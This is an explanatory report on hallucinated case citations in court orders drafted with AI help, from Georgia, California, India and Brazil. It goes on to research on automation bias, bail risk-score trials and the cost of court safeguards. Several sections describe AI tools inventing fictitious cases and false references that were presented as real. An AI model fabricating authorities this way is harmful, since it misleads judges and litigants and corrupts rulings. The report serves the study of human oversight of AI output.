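Judges in many state courts commonly rely on lawyers to draft their orders, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *Georgia Trial Court Cites Likely AI-Hallucinated Cases (Possibly Borrowed from Party's Filing)* (2025) points out. A judge may announce a decision at the end of a hearing, and someone then has to write it up with facts, reasons and citations. The winning lawyer is an obvious choice because they have just argued for the result and the court does not pay for the work. The other side can object to the wording. Courts used this method long before generative AI, and California judges were ruling on objections to lawyers' proposed orders by 1996.

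When judges sign orders drafted by lawyers, AI-written text can enter a ruling even if nobody at the court uses AI. For example, a lawyer copies a false citation from a brief into a proposed order, and the judge signs it. A judge who checks only whether the draft matches the decision announced in court may miss the false citation, because the draft states the decision correctly.

### Three orders in Georgia

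In the Georgia case *Shahid v. Esaam*, a man obtained a divorce in 2022 after notifying his wife only by publication, a form of public notice for people whose address is unknown. She later asked the court to reopen the case, arguing that he had not tried hard enough to find her. His lawyer opposed the request with a brief that cited fictitious cases. The court denied the request in an order that the same lawyer had apparently drafted and that cited two of those cases.

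On appeal, the wife pointed out the two cases. The husband's lawyer ignored the point and filed a new brief in which 11 of the 15 citations were fictitious or irrelevant. In *Shahid v. Esaam* (Watkins, 2025), the Georgia Court of Appeals said it could not meaningfully review an order that relied on cases that did not exist. The court threw out the order, required a new hearing and imposed a $2,500 penalty on the lawyer, the most the law allowed. It made no finding about who or what had put the false cases into the order, and could only speculate that AI had written the appeal brief.

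In *Payne v. State*, Hannah Payne, who is serving life plus 13 years for murder and other crimes, asked for a new trial. A prosecutor used AI to draft the state's briefs and a proposed order denying the request, and did not verify the citations. The trial judge's September 2025 order denying her a new trial contained nine citations to cases that did not exist or did not support the point they were cited for. The Georgia Supreme Court later identified two more.

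According to Law&Crime's *Citations to cases that don't exist*, the prosecutor's draft was 37 pages long and the judge's version was 33, but both had the same number of citations. Someone at the trial court had therefore edited the text, apparently without looking up the cases.

Payne's lawyer missed the errors too, and told the justices that he sometimes doesn't read every case his opponent cites. Chief Justice Nels Peterson raised the problem at a hearing in March 2026. The prosecutor first said she did not believe the false citations had been in her draft, then admitted in an affidavit that she had used AI and had not checked its citations.

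In May, Land (2026) announced in *Payne v. State* that the justices were suspending the prosecutor from practising before them for six months and telling the trial court to issue a new order that neither side's lawyers had prepared. The district attorney also changed her office's policies to cover AI, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Clayton prosecutor who used AI gets suspended from Georgia Supreme Court* (2026). Land complained that the justices had spent significant time and resources on the misconduct instead of deciding Payne's appeal. The trial court's failure to check the citations had created work for the state's highest court, and the trial court now had to write the order itself.

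In June 2026 the Georgia Court of Appeals criticised another order, this time drafted by the plaintiffs' lawyer. According to EDRM's *Trial Court's Order Contained Hallucinated Mistake* (2026), the order relied on at least one invented case, misquoted others, omitted binding Georgia precedent and confused constitutional claims with employment discrimination. The appeal judges found it "regrettable" that the trial court had noticed none of this. A quick search would have exposed the invented case, though not the missing precedent. The trial court had probably signed the order before the Supreme Court's warning in May, so the case does not show that trial judges ignored the warning.

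### From a blogger's article to a California order

*Campos & Munoz* began as a dispute between former partners over a dog. The opinion, which the State Bar of California's *Is the Use of AI a Choice?* reprints, traces how a non-existent case reached a court order:

1. A blogger's article on Reddit described "Marriage of Twigg" as a landmark ruling of the California Supreme Court.
2. A friend sent the article to Leslie Munoz, who had the dog. She cited the case in a declaration to the court. Her cousin, a lawyer who represented her for free, cited it in a letter to the other side, along with a false citation to a case called "Teegarden".
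3. The lawyer for her former partner, Joan Pablo Torres Campos, filed a reply without noticing that Twigg did not exist.
4. In September 2024 a court commissioner acting as a temporary judge ruled for Munoz and told Torres's lawyer to write the order.
5. Torres's lawyer included both false cases, and the court approved the order as consistent with its oral ruling.
6. Munoz's lawyer cited both cases again on appeal. She later said she had assumed that someone had already vetted them because they were in the court's official record.

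Torres's lawyer wrote the order against her own client. She had every reason to challenge the cases, but she copied them into the order and exposed them only about a year later, while trying to revive an appeal that the court had dismissed. Opposing lawyers may not check a draft order for errors, even when a court counts on them to do so.

AI's role is less certain here than in Payne's case. Nobody established where the blogger got the Twigg citation. According to the appeal court, AI apparently generated the false Teegarden citation. When Torres's lawyer challenged Twigg, Munoz's lawyer insisted that it was real and supplied a false decision date and more false references. She later conceded that these might have come from AI tools.

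In March 2026 the appeal court held that a judge who relies on fictional cases in any material way abuses the court's discretion. But it let the order stand because Torres's own lawyer had written it and had not objected. The court ordered Munoz's lawyer to pay $5,000 and recommended that the state consider rules on verifying citations in orders that lawyers draft. Eight days later it added that California's existing standard on checking AI material appears to apply only when judges or their staff use AI themselves, so it would not cover a judge who signs a lawyer's AI-written draft.

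The court found that the commissioner had made an error, but it punished only the lawyer. Yvonne Campos, a judge on the San Diego court where the case began, later said that the decision made signing unchecked AI work grounds for discipline, according to *U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge* (Saxena, 2026). Her description goes further than the opinion does.

### Cases in India and Brazil

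In August 2025 a junior civil judge in the Indian city of Vijayawada issued an order in a property dispute, The News' *India's SC angry after junior judge cites fake AI-generated orders* reports. The order cited four judgments that did not exist. The defendants discovered this and challenged the order, according to The Federal's *Indian courts have an AI problem*. The High Court of Andhra Pradesh recognised that AI had generated the citations, but it only recorded a word of caution and upheld the order on its merits, Law.asia reports.

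The defendants then went to India's Supreme Court, which took up the case in February 2026 (*Gummadi Usha Rani v. Sure Mallikarjuna Rao*, 2026). The justices said that basing a decision on fake judgments is misconduct, not an error in decision-making, according to The Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Fake Judgments Under Fire As Supreme Court, Bombay HC Warn Lawyers*. They attributed the use of AI to the trial court, not to a lawyer's draft. Treating such lapses as misconduct gives judges a strong reason to check citations, but it may also make them less willing to explain honestly how a mistake happened, including whether they were short of time.

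In November 2023, Brazil's National Council of Justice was investigating Jefferson Rodrigues, a federal judge in the state of Acre, over a ruling that wrongly attributed past decisions to the Superior Court of Justice. Rodrigues said a "trusted advisor" had written it with help from AI. He called it a "mere mistake" and blamed "the work overload facing judges", according to The Star's *Brazil judge investigated for AI errors in ruling* (2023).

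AI-written rulings can also have defects that checking the citations would not reveal. An appeals panel in Brazil's Federal District annulled a small-claims judgment drafted with generative AI because it lacked effective human reasoning (Sampaio, in *Acórdão Nº 2040029*).

### Did a shortage cause these errors?

Few of the judges who issued these orders have explained publicly why they missed the errors.

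| Order | Explanation for the missed errors | Role of workload |
|---|---|---|
| Neals, New Jersey | Staff filed an early draft by mistake | Not mentioned |
| Wingate, Mississippi | "A lapse in human oversight" | A "very busy docket", but not as the cause |
| *Shahid*, Georgia | None from the trial judge in the appeal opinion | Not mentioned |
| *Payne*, Georgia | None from the trial judge in the Supreme Court's opinion | Not mentioned |
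| *Campos & Munoz*, California | None from the commissioner in the appeal opinion | Appeal court notes that trial courts often have to rely on parties to write orders |
| Rodrigues, Brazil | Work overload | Given as the cause |

Rodrigues is the only judge in the table who blamed workload, and he was defending himself to investigators. His explanation is plausible given how many cases Brazilian judges handle, but it comes with no figures for his own caseload. Wingate identified the failure to review the draft as the root cause. He mentioned his busy docket only at the end of his letter, while assuring the senators that he holds his staff to high standards. He did not blame the docket or the short time that an emergency order leaves for review.

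Others have suggested different causes. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use*, Grassley warned against "laziness, apathy or overreliance on artificial assistance". The legal news site Above the Law wrote of "a busy or apathetic judge" in its commentary on *Shahid*, but the appeal opinion contains nothing about the trial judge's workload.

The two federal cases also show that staff and software are not enough to prevent such errors. Both judges had law clerks, a citation-checking tool and a routine for using them, but the drafts bypassed that routine. More clerks would have helped only if the court had also prevented opinions from being filed without approval.

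The practice of asking lawyers to write orders is more strongly linked to a shortage of resources. The California appeal court accepted that trial courts "must often rely on the parties" for this work. Speakers at the conference Saxena covered described judges who handle more than 100 cases on some mornings, and a judge with that many cases could not write every order. The practice explains how a lawyer's false citation can get into a ruling, but not why a particular judge failed to check it.

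Even a busy court has time for the 30-second search that Chandrachud described, but in *Payne* it would have caught only about half of the false citations. Peterson counted at least five citations to cases that did not exist and at least five more to real cases that did not support the point. To catch the second group, a clerk would have had to read the cases.

### Errors that nobody has noticed

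These cases do not give a failure rate, because nobody knows how many court orders contain AI-written text. A database kept by Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, lists more than 1,400 cases in three years in which courts addressed AI errors, according to Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them*. It includes many errors in lawyers' and litigants' filings, which a court may have caught before ruling, and it cannot include errors that nobody noticed. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) does not systematically track what federal judges do about AI errors in litigants' filings.

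The known cases also overrepresent disputes in which someone was looking for mistakes. CorMedix had lawyers with a reason to study every line of an opinion against their client, and Payne's case reached a state supreme court. The defendant in a Los Angeles debt case usually doesn't respond, so a false citation in the judgment could never be noticed. Invented cases are also easier to prove than a misleading summary or a missing precedent, so they probably make up a larger share of the known errors than of all errors.

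An audit like the one in Los Angeles could estimate the real rate by checking the citations in a random sample of signed orders. It would need some orders from before 2022 as a baseline, because lawyers also misquoted cases before chatbots were available.

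## Does a heavier workload make reviewers defer to the tool?

Most of the judges who issued orders with false citations have not said whether they were too busy to check. Research on automated advice contains two opposite predictions about busy reviewers. One is that they accept more of the tool's output, right or wrong, because accepting takes less effort than checking. The other is that they have no capacity to act on it, so they work as they did before the tool arrived.

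Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, express the second idea as a formula. Let *J* be the chance that a judge follows a recommendation he or she would otherwise have rejected:

*J* = *b* − *f*(*h*)

Here *b* is the judge's baseline willingness to follow the tool, *h* is the share of past cases in which the judge saw a high-risk warning, and *f* rises with *h*. Under this formula, which is an assumption about behaviour rather than a measurement, a judge who can investigate only a few warnings a day pays less attention to each one as warnings become more common.

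A heavier workload could make reviewers defer more to some tools and less to others, depending on what happens if the reviewer does nothing. A draft order goes ahead unless someone changes it, so a clerk who has no time to review it accepts it by default. A judge who is given a bail score still has to decide the case, and can do so without reading the score if time is short.

### Two field trials of a bail score

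The best-known trial took place in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decides at a first hearing whether to require cash bail. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) describe the trial in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*. Court employees calculated the Public Safety Assessment for every defendant but gave it to the judge only if the case number was even. Clerks assigned the numbers in order of arrival and prosecutors could not manipulate them, so the choice of cases in which the judge saw the assessment was close to random.

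In the 1,891 cases from the first year, the score had little overall effect. The judge released defendants without cash bail in 705 of 943 cases without the score and 705 of 948 cases with it.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), a later analysis of almost the same data, found two small shifts that cancelled out in these nearly identical totals. When the tool recommended cash bail, the judge imposed it in 43% of cases without seeing the score and 52% after seeing it. When the tool recommended release, the judge imposed cash bail in 15% of cases without the score and 11% with it.

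Judges agreed with the tool in 69.9% of cases when they had not seen its score and 75.5% when they had, so most of the agreement would have happened without the score. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give 70% as the rate at which judges followed the score, but that figure matches the rate of agreement in cases where the judge had not seen it.

The tool's recommendations alone would have predicted missed court dates and new violent crime less accurately than the judge did, mainly because they were too harsh. The judge moved slightly towards those recommendations with no measurable change in error rate, which is some evidence against serious over-reliance.

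But Raji and Liu point out that only one judge took part. They also argue that a judge who sees a score in half of all cases may ignore it to treat defendants consistently. A court that provided the score in every case might see a larger effect.

*Triage Score* reports a larger trial, which covered 9,855 first arrests in four Utah counties. Utah judges decide from the charges, a police statement of a paragraph or two and any criminal record search they choose to run. No lawyer speaks for either side. If a lack of information makes judges defer, the score should have had more influence in Utah.

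| Share of all cases | Dane County, no score | Dane County, score | Utah, no score | Utah, score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge agreed with the tool | 69.9% | 75.5% | 42.3% | 48.3% |
| Judge imposed cash bail against a release recommendation | 9.4% | 7.4% | 52.7% | 46.1% |
| Judge released against the tool's recommendation | 20.7% | 17.1% | 5.0% | 5.6% |

Judges' agreement with the tool rose by about six percentage points in both Wisconsin and Utah. The comparison is rough, because the tool was harsher than the judge in Wisconsin and much more lenient than the judges in Utah. Still, Utah's judges had very little other information, and they continued to reject most release recommendations. Neither trial varied caseload.

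### Modest effects and no proof of over-reliance

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also found at most modest effects in other studies of risk tools. In one laboratory experiment, participants changed their prediction in only 7% of cases after seeing the algorithm's advice. In another, people given advice predicted more accurately than people without it but less accurately than the algorithm, so they must have rejected some good advice. The meta-analysis of 22 observational studies found small reductions in incarceration, though the evidence was of low quality.

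The review's conclusion that the evidence does not suggest over-reliance is a fair reading of this research, but judges in the busiest courts could still be relying too much on the tool. If judges in crowded courts follow the score and those in quieter courts ignore it, an average across both would not show the difference.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report no study that varied caseload. They mention workload only in their suggestions for future research, as something that may affect how people respond to decision aids. Their search was not exhaustive, so they may have missed such a study. They also left out tools that summarise files or draft documents.

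The effects may be modest partly because judges already use their own shortcuts. Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, analysed 22,361 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. They set aside decisions that no simple rule could explain, which were 2% to 33% of cases, depending on the magistrate. For 17 of the magistrates, a short series of yes-or-no questions about facts such as age and previous warrants reproduced at least 85% of the remaining decisions.

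The rules differed between magistrates. A magistrate reached the same result in similar cases about 76% of the time, while two different magistrates agreed only about 55% of the time. A magistrate with a quick rule doesn't need a score to get through a long list of cases, which fits the prediction that busy judges keep deciding cases as they did before. But Manchanda and colleagues did not test whether magistrates relied on their rules more on busy days.

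### Kentucky's judges returned to their habits

In 2011 Kentucky made risk assessment mandatory in bail decisions. Over the following months, the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points, according to The Intercept (2020). By the start of 2016 more than half of that increase had disappeared.

In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, the law professor Megan Stevenson analysed more than a million Kentucky criminal cases. She found that judges significantly changed how they set bail, but the number of people released rose only slightly. Missed court dates and pretrial crime also rose. The changes faded as judges returned to their previous habits. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite similar evidence from Virginia, where a sentencing tool's influence declined over time.

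The tool's influence declined in Kentucky, whereas it should have grown if judges had gradually come to trust the tool without checking it. Judges may have been too busy to use the tool, but they may also have distrusted it or preferred their old methods. To separate these explanations, a researcher would have to compare judges whose caseloads grew with judges whose caseloads did not.

Judges may also follow a recommendation for reasons unrelated to workload. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in Kentucky in which judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. A lenient recommendation increased lenient bail decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. Albright's explanation, similar to what some judges told Esthappan, is that a recommendation protects judges from blame if a decision turns out badly. That would give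 them a reason to follow it even when they have plenty of time.

### When following the tool more often does no harm

Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, found that 15% of judges followed release recommendations less than 40% of the time, while 22% followed them more than 70% of the time (Anwar, Engberg and colleagues, 2024, *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment*). A judge's area, previous occupation and age helped predict how often the judge followed them.

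Workload was not among the named predictors. Nothing observed about the judges explained about half of the variation, so workload could account for some of that half. The judge's area might also partly reflect how busy the local court is.

Judges who followed the recommendations at a high rate released more than three times as many defendants as those who did so at a low rate, but the defendants assigned to the two groups reoffended at the same rate. Racial disparities in detention were also smaller where judges followed the tool more often. In courts like these, judges who accepted more release recommendations because they were rushed might make better decisions on average.

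### Experiments outside courts

The idea that workload encourages automation bias comes largely from research in other fields, including medicine. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt published a systematic review of automation bias in a medical informatics journal in 2012. According to *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, they reasoned that time pressure uses up mental capacity and that people with less to spare rely more on the machine. They also listed inexperience, overconfidence, trust in the system and interface design as possible influences.

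Later results are mixed. In a 2017 review, Lyell and colleagues could not establish that these factors contribute consistently. Rice and colleagues found in 2008 that people under time pressure relied more on automation, but Rieger and Manzey found in 2022 that they relied on it less. The difference may lie in the task. A hurried person may skip the machine if consulting it takes time, but if its answer is already on the screen, accepting it is the quickest way to finish.

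An experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) comes closer to the conditions of reviewing drafts. 2,784 people labelled material with the help of AI suggestions, each in a randomly assigned version of the task. Participants corrected fewer of the wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort, and those with a favourable attitude to AI also corrected fewer.

This result supports the prediction that reviewers accept output to save effort. The experiment changed how much effort each correction took rather than the number of items in the queue, but for a clerk the two are related. If fixing a wrong recommendation means searching 55 pages, every additional file in the queue leaves less time for that search.

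Evidence of automation bias also depends on who takes part in the study. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks where they had no stake or expertise, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. When experts did a task from their own job, the evidence of bias was much weaker or absent.

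That is mildly reassuring about judges, who know the law and have to answer for their decisions, but less so about court staff with a quota. According to the survey, the online workers behave as they do because they try to complete as many tasks as possible as quickly as possible. An attorney with four minutes per debt file has more expertise but faces some of the same pressure. The Los Angeles law students, who corrected more than half of the tool's mistakes, had a looser time limit.

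Staff in other fields have also ignored tools. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, describe a widely used hospital system for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening condition. It raised alerts for 18% of all hospital patients but missed 67% of those who had sepsis. Frequent poor alerts can cause "alert fatigue", in which staff stop responding. In a large pilot, employment caseworkers largely ignored suggestions about which programme would suit each jobseeker.

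Neither example isolates the effect of workload, because poor alerts would also annoy staff who had plenty of time. Research outside courts makes it plausible that workload affects how much reviewers check a tool's output, but the findings are too inconsistent to predict the size or even the direction of the effect for a particular court tool.

### A model in which overrides are limited

Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026), in *Budgeting Discretion*, treat overrides as a limited resource. A caseworker who overrides the standard rule to give one family scarce housing has fewer places left for the next family. Managers may also tolerate only a few exceptions. In their model, a worker has *k* overrides to use across a series of cases and sees how much each one would improve the outcome before deciding whether to use it.

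The worker should override only if the gain now exceeds the value of saving that override for later. If *V*(*n*, *k*) is the total benefit the worker can expect with *n* further cases to come and *k* overrides left, then:

threshold = *V*(*n*, *k*) − *V*(*n*, *k* − 1)

Suppose a reviewer has one override left, and the gain from using it in any case is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The calculation starts from the end:

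- With one further case to come, a saved override will bring an average gain of 0.5. The reviewer should use it now only for a gain above 0.5.
- With two further cases, the reviewer has a 50% chance of finding a gain above 0.5 in the next one, and such gains average 0.75. Otherwise the reviewer keeps the override for the last case, where it is worth 0.5. The threshold is 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.625.
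- With three further cases, the chance that the next gain exceeds 0.625 is 37.5%, and such gains average 0.8125. The threshold is 0.375 × 0.8125 + 0.625 × 0.625, or about 0.695.

Each threshold is (1 + *t*²)/2, where *t* is the previous threshold. With ten further cases to come, the threshold is about 0.86. The reviewer should then let the tool's recommendation stand even if overriding it would bring a gain of 0.8, because a better use for the override will probably come along. With two further cases to come, having a second override lowers the threshold from 0.625 to 0.375.

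The size of the stakes does not affect how often the reviewer overrides, because if every gain were ten times larger, the threshold for overriding would be ten times larger too. Pokharel and colleagues prove this for a broad family of distributions and show that the frequency of overrides depends on the distribution's shape. The best policy is to wait for the largest gains when a few cases bring enormous ones, but to override earlier when most gains are similar, since waiting then achieves little.

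The researchers compared the model with records from homelessness services in St. Louis from 2008 to 2014. Caseworkers placed households in either an emergency shelter or transitional housing, which was scarcer and offered more stability. The caseworkers had no algorithm at the time, so the researchers inferred their usual rule from past placements and counted departures from it as overrides.

Caseworkers' overrides varied with the number of available places. A typical increase in departures from transitional housing during the previous week was associated with 19% lower odds that a caseworker would send a household to a shelter when the usual rule pointed to transitional housing. Overrides were also more common on Mondays, which the model can explain as caseworkers using a limited supply early. But Pokharel and colleagues acknowledge that the households that waited over the weekend may have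 had more unusual needs.

The housing data fit the model but do not test how caseload affects review. The model also assumes a strict limit on overrides, but most judges can override a tool as often as they like. The closest match among court tools is Virginia's 15% limit on overrides, which gives pretrial officers a reason to save them for the most important cases.

### If careful reviews are the limited resource

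The model is more useful for courts if careful reviews, rather than overrides, are limited. Pokharel and colleagues did not test this extension. Suppose a clerk has time to review one file carefully in each batch and accepts the tool's recommendation in the others. As in the example above, a careful review has a benefit between 0 and 1, which the clerk can estimate at a glance when each file arrives.

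| Files per careful review | Benefit needed to review the first file | Chance that the clerk reviews the first file | Share of the possible benefit with the best rule | Share if the clerk always reviews the first file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 50% | 63% | 50% |
| 3 | 0.625 | 38% | 46% | 33% |
| 4 | 0.695 | 30% | 37% | 25% |

As the batch grows, the clerk accepts more recommendations without a careful look because there are more files for each review the clerk can do. The rising acceptance rate would look like growing automation bias, even though the clerk trusts the tool no more than before. Choosing the right files to review preserves some of the benefit of full review, but with four files per review, even the best rule loses 63% of it.

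The clerk also needs some sign of which files deserve attention. A missing date might be one, but a draft that omits a controlling precedent can look perfect. If nothing distinguishes the bad files, choosing which to review works no better than always reviewing the first file in the batch. Under a heavier workload, the clerk would then miss more of the errors that are hardest to see.

For a bail score, the same shortage could make the tool less influential as caseloads grow, because a judge who has no time to consider the score falls back on a personal rule. A study that measured only how often people agree with a tool could therefore find that a heavier workload raises agreement in one court and lowers it in another, even if it reduces checking in both.

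### A study that would settle the question

A decisive study would vary the tool and the workload separately. Court attorneys would review debt files with or without a tool, and researchers would randomly assign each week either the normal number of files per attorney or twice that number. The four combinations would provide every figure needed to compare short-staffed and well-staffed courts.

The files would come from finished cases, and some would contain defects that independent readers had already confirmed. The researchers would record how many defects the attorneys caught and whether they opened the source pages. Busy attorneys who defer to the tool would accept more of its wrong answers. The researchers would also have to include files in which the tool correctly recommends extra work, because busy attorneys who keep to their usual routine instead of deferring would act on fewer of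 those recommendations.

A large court could run such a study. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a 15-percentage-point difference in how much the tool helps under normal and heavy workloads, the study would need about 350 defective files in each of the four groups. If one file in ten were defective, that would mean 14,000 reviews. At eight minutes per file in normal weeks and four in heavy weeks, they would take about 1,400 hours, less than one employee's working year. The study would actually need more reviews than this, because reviews by the same attorney resemble each other.

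Raji and Liu suggest also randomising how often reviewers see the tool's output, so that some see it in every case and others in only a fraction. This would show whether seeing the output only some of the time makes people ignore it, as may have happened in Dane County. The study should also run for many months, since Kentucky's early results would have been a misleading guide to how judges used the tool five years later.

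Researchers could run a cheaper test with the Utah data. The trial randomised the score, and judges entered their decisions in an online system that probably recorded the time. Comparing the score's effect on busy and quiet days would show whether judges rely on it more when they have more files. With 9,855 cases, the comparison could detect a difference in effect of about six percentage points. It could not show whether the judges' decisions were right, and busy days may bring different cases. But it would be the first direct evidence from a court on whether workload changes how judges use a score.

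## Safeguards and what they cost a court

A court that wants an AI tool now has to choose its safeguards without experiments on workload, because nobody has run them. Each safeguard takes staff time or money. International bodies, lawmakers and court organisations have proposed safeguards for deciding whether to adopt a tool, checking its output in each case and monitoring it over time, but few of these proposals come with funding.

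### Deciding whether to adopt a tool

Satterthwaite, the UN Special Rapporteur, recommends that judges decide whether courts use AI and which tools. Her main concern is judicial independence, because a government or company that controls a tool may influence the decisions judges make with it. She also wants courts to ask, before adopting a tool, what harm it could do, whether they can eliminate that harm and whether a less risky solution exists. Her recommendations do not bind any country.

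The less risky solution may also be cheaper. Brazil's rule on dormant tax suits did not depend on AI, even though Satterthwaite cites Brazil, with its huge backlog, as a country where many people think faster decisions justify the risks of AI. A written checklist in Los Angeles would not depend on AI either. A court that followed Satterthwaite's advice would try such measures first, or at least compare them with the software.

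She recommends that predictive analytics never serve as a basis for prosecution or detention. A judge then couldn't cite a high risk score as a reason to keep a defendant in jail, but might still use a low score to support release.

Giving judges control over AI adoption also gives them more work. Satterthwaite wants them to receive training, run pilots, and consult technologists, lawyers and the public. She supports a global AI fund with some money reserved for legal uses. She also asks governments to pay for judiciaries' AI guidelines, but not for the hours judges would spend choosing tools or checking output.

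UNESCO launched AI guidelines for courts on 4 December 2025. They contain 15 principles, including human oversight and auditability, and give separate advice to court organisations and individual judges, according to Digital Watch's *UNESCO launches AI guidelines for courts and tribunals*. Auditability means that outsiders can examine how a tool works and what it has done. A court has to secure this before it signs a contract, because it may be unable to recover records the software never kept. In the same week, CEPEJ, a Council of Europe body, adopted its *Guidelines on the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Courts* (2025), which cover public control of the tools and access to a human judge. Both sets of guidelines are voluntary.

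UNESCO's 2023 survey found that 44% of respondents had used AI for work, but only 9% had received training or had access to guidelines. Satterthwaite cites the same 9% more narrowly, as the share whose organisation had issued guidelines. The survey drew more than 500 responses from 96 countries, according to ITU's *The Future of AI in the Judiciary*. That is an average of about five per country, so the figures cannot describe any one court system. More courts have also issued guidance since then.

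### What preparation costs

The most practical guide for American courts is NCSC's *AI Readiness for the State Courts* (2025). It recommends a governance committee that includes judges or administrators with the power to make decisions, technical and data experts, and the clerical staff who do the work. Over a year of monthly meetings, the committee writes principles and a policy on AI use, plans training, assesses the court's data and selects a first project. If ten people met for two hours a month, the meetings would take 240 hours of their combined time. A State Justice Institute grant paid for the guide, but a court that follows it has to supply the staff.

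NCSC advises courts to begin with a small internal project that does not affect case outcomes and takes six to 12 months. The committee scores each candidate from 1 to 5 on seven criteria, including risk, time savings and staff support. If a court only adds up the scores, a high-risk tool can rank first. A tool that scored 1 for risk, the worst possible score, and 5 on everything else would get 31 out of 35, while one that scored 4 on every criterion would get 28. A court could avoid this by setting a minimum score for risk before it considers the other criteria.

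The court in Orange County, California, chose a project that fits this advice. High turnover had left about half of its entry-level staff with less than two years in their jobs, so it built EVA, a chatbot that answers their questions about court procedure and cites its sources. This is a clear case of a staff shortage leading a court to adopt AI. EVA also exposed outdated and inconsistent procedures, which the court then had to correct.

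The guide includes two sample budgets for unnamed courts, which seem to be illustrations. In one, a medium-sized court buys software that processes electronic filings:

| Item | Cost or saving |
|---|---|
| Licence and customisation | $180,000 |
| Hardware | $65,000 |
| Staff training | $45,000 |
| Integration, security and compliance paperwork | $80,000 |
| Labour saved each year | $220,000 |

According to NCSC, the project pays for itself within 16 months. That matches the first three costs, which total $290,000. The fourth raises the total to $370,000, which the labour savings would take about 20 months to cover. Neither this budget nor the one for the other example, a scheduling system, has a line for auditing the software's decisions after launch. An administrator who copied these budgets would ask the legislature for money to install a tool but not to check whether it works.

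Choosing the wrong software can be expensive. Nevada's courts needed a better way to monitor guardians, who manage the affairs of people unable to do so themselves, because some courts were tracking cases on sticky notes. The state bought software to build a monitoring portal that flags signs of financial fraud, then found it too inflexible and moved the project to a product it already owned. The project's manager said that, from the start, the court should have involved everyone who would develop the portal. A court with few technical staff is more likely to make this kind of mistake and less able to pay for it.

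### What the EU AI Act asks of courts

The European Union's AI Act imposes legal duties on some judicial AI. Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, includes systems that help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to particular facts. Purely administrative tools, such as software that removes names from judgments, are not on the list. Article 6 also exempts some systems that perform only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, unless they profile people. A vendor might argue that a summarising tool only prepares the judge's work, even though a summary can leave out a decisive fact.

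Article 14 requires the company that develops a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, although awareness does not give a busy reviewer time to look for contrary evidence.

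Article 26 applies to the organisation that uses the system, which would usually be the court. The court must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. It must also monitor the system, report serious incidents and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. Article 27 also requires public bodies to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use most high-risk systems.

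The requirement for "necessary support" is the closest the Act comes to addressing workload. A judge who has the training and authority to reject a draft but no time to read it arguably lacks that support. But the Act sets no maximum number of cases per reviewer or minimum time per case, and it leaves organisations free to decide how to use their resources. It also provides no funding for reviewers. A court that cannot afford them can comply by not using the system, so unlike Pennsylvania's unfunded mandate, the duty applies only if the court uses the system.

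The Act originally scheduled these duties to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest. A court therefore needs to confirm which date is in force before it plans its staffing.

### New York puts the duty on each user

New York's court system adopted an interim policy in October 2025 that covers all its judges and employees. They may use only approved generative AI products and must complete training first (New York State Unified Court System, *Chief Administrative Judge Zayas Unveils Policy for AI Use*, 2025). Anyone who produces a document with AI must review it thoroughly and correct any errors or bias. This duty is broader than the EU's because it applies to every use of generative AI, including drafting a letter or a job description. But the policy does not require the court system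 to give reviewers any support beyond training.

Checking a tool's output can cancel out the tool's benefit. The policy describes summarising as perhaps the most valuable use of AI, because reading the original might take "an enormous amount of time". But if colleagues will rely on the summary or the court will publish it, someone must check it against the original. As with a draft order, finding omissions means reading the whole document.

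Satterthwaite calls this problem "the myth of verification", and adds that nobody can tell from a single output whether flawed data influenced it. She therefore wants courts to decide whether verification is feasible before they give a task to an AI tool. For example, a court might approve a tool that extracts dates and links each one to its source page, but reject one that writes free-form summaries of testimony.

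Of the requirements in New York's policy, training most obviously takes staff time. The policy does not specify how long the courses last, but even short ones take many hours across a large court. Orange County's court in California, for example, has about 1,500 employees. If each took a two-hour course, the training would take 3,000 hours, which is almost two years of one person's full-time case work by California's measure. The court would have to repeat some of the training as the tools changed.

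Price also affects which tools New York's staff can use. As of October 2025, the approved list included the free version of ChatGPT, but staff could not use paid subscriptions. They could also use a free Microsoft chatbot on the court's private system, but not a more capable paid version. Staff may not upload court filings to a public service such as ChatGPT, even when the filings are public records, so an employee who wants help with a case file has to use the private system.

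Some courts add a second person to the process. A Connecticut policy that NCSC quotes requires employees to get a supervisor's approval each time they use a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. That might prevent some unsuitable uses, but the supervisor approves the task before seeing the output, so this step can't catch errors in a draft. If each request took two minutes, 50 requests a week would take about 87 hours of supervisors' time a year.

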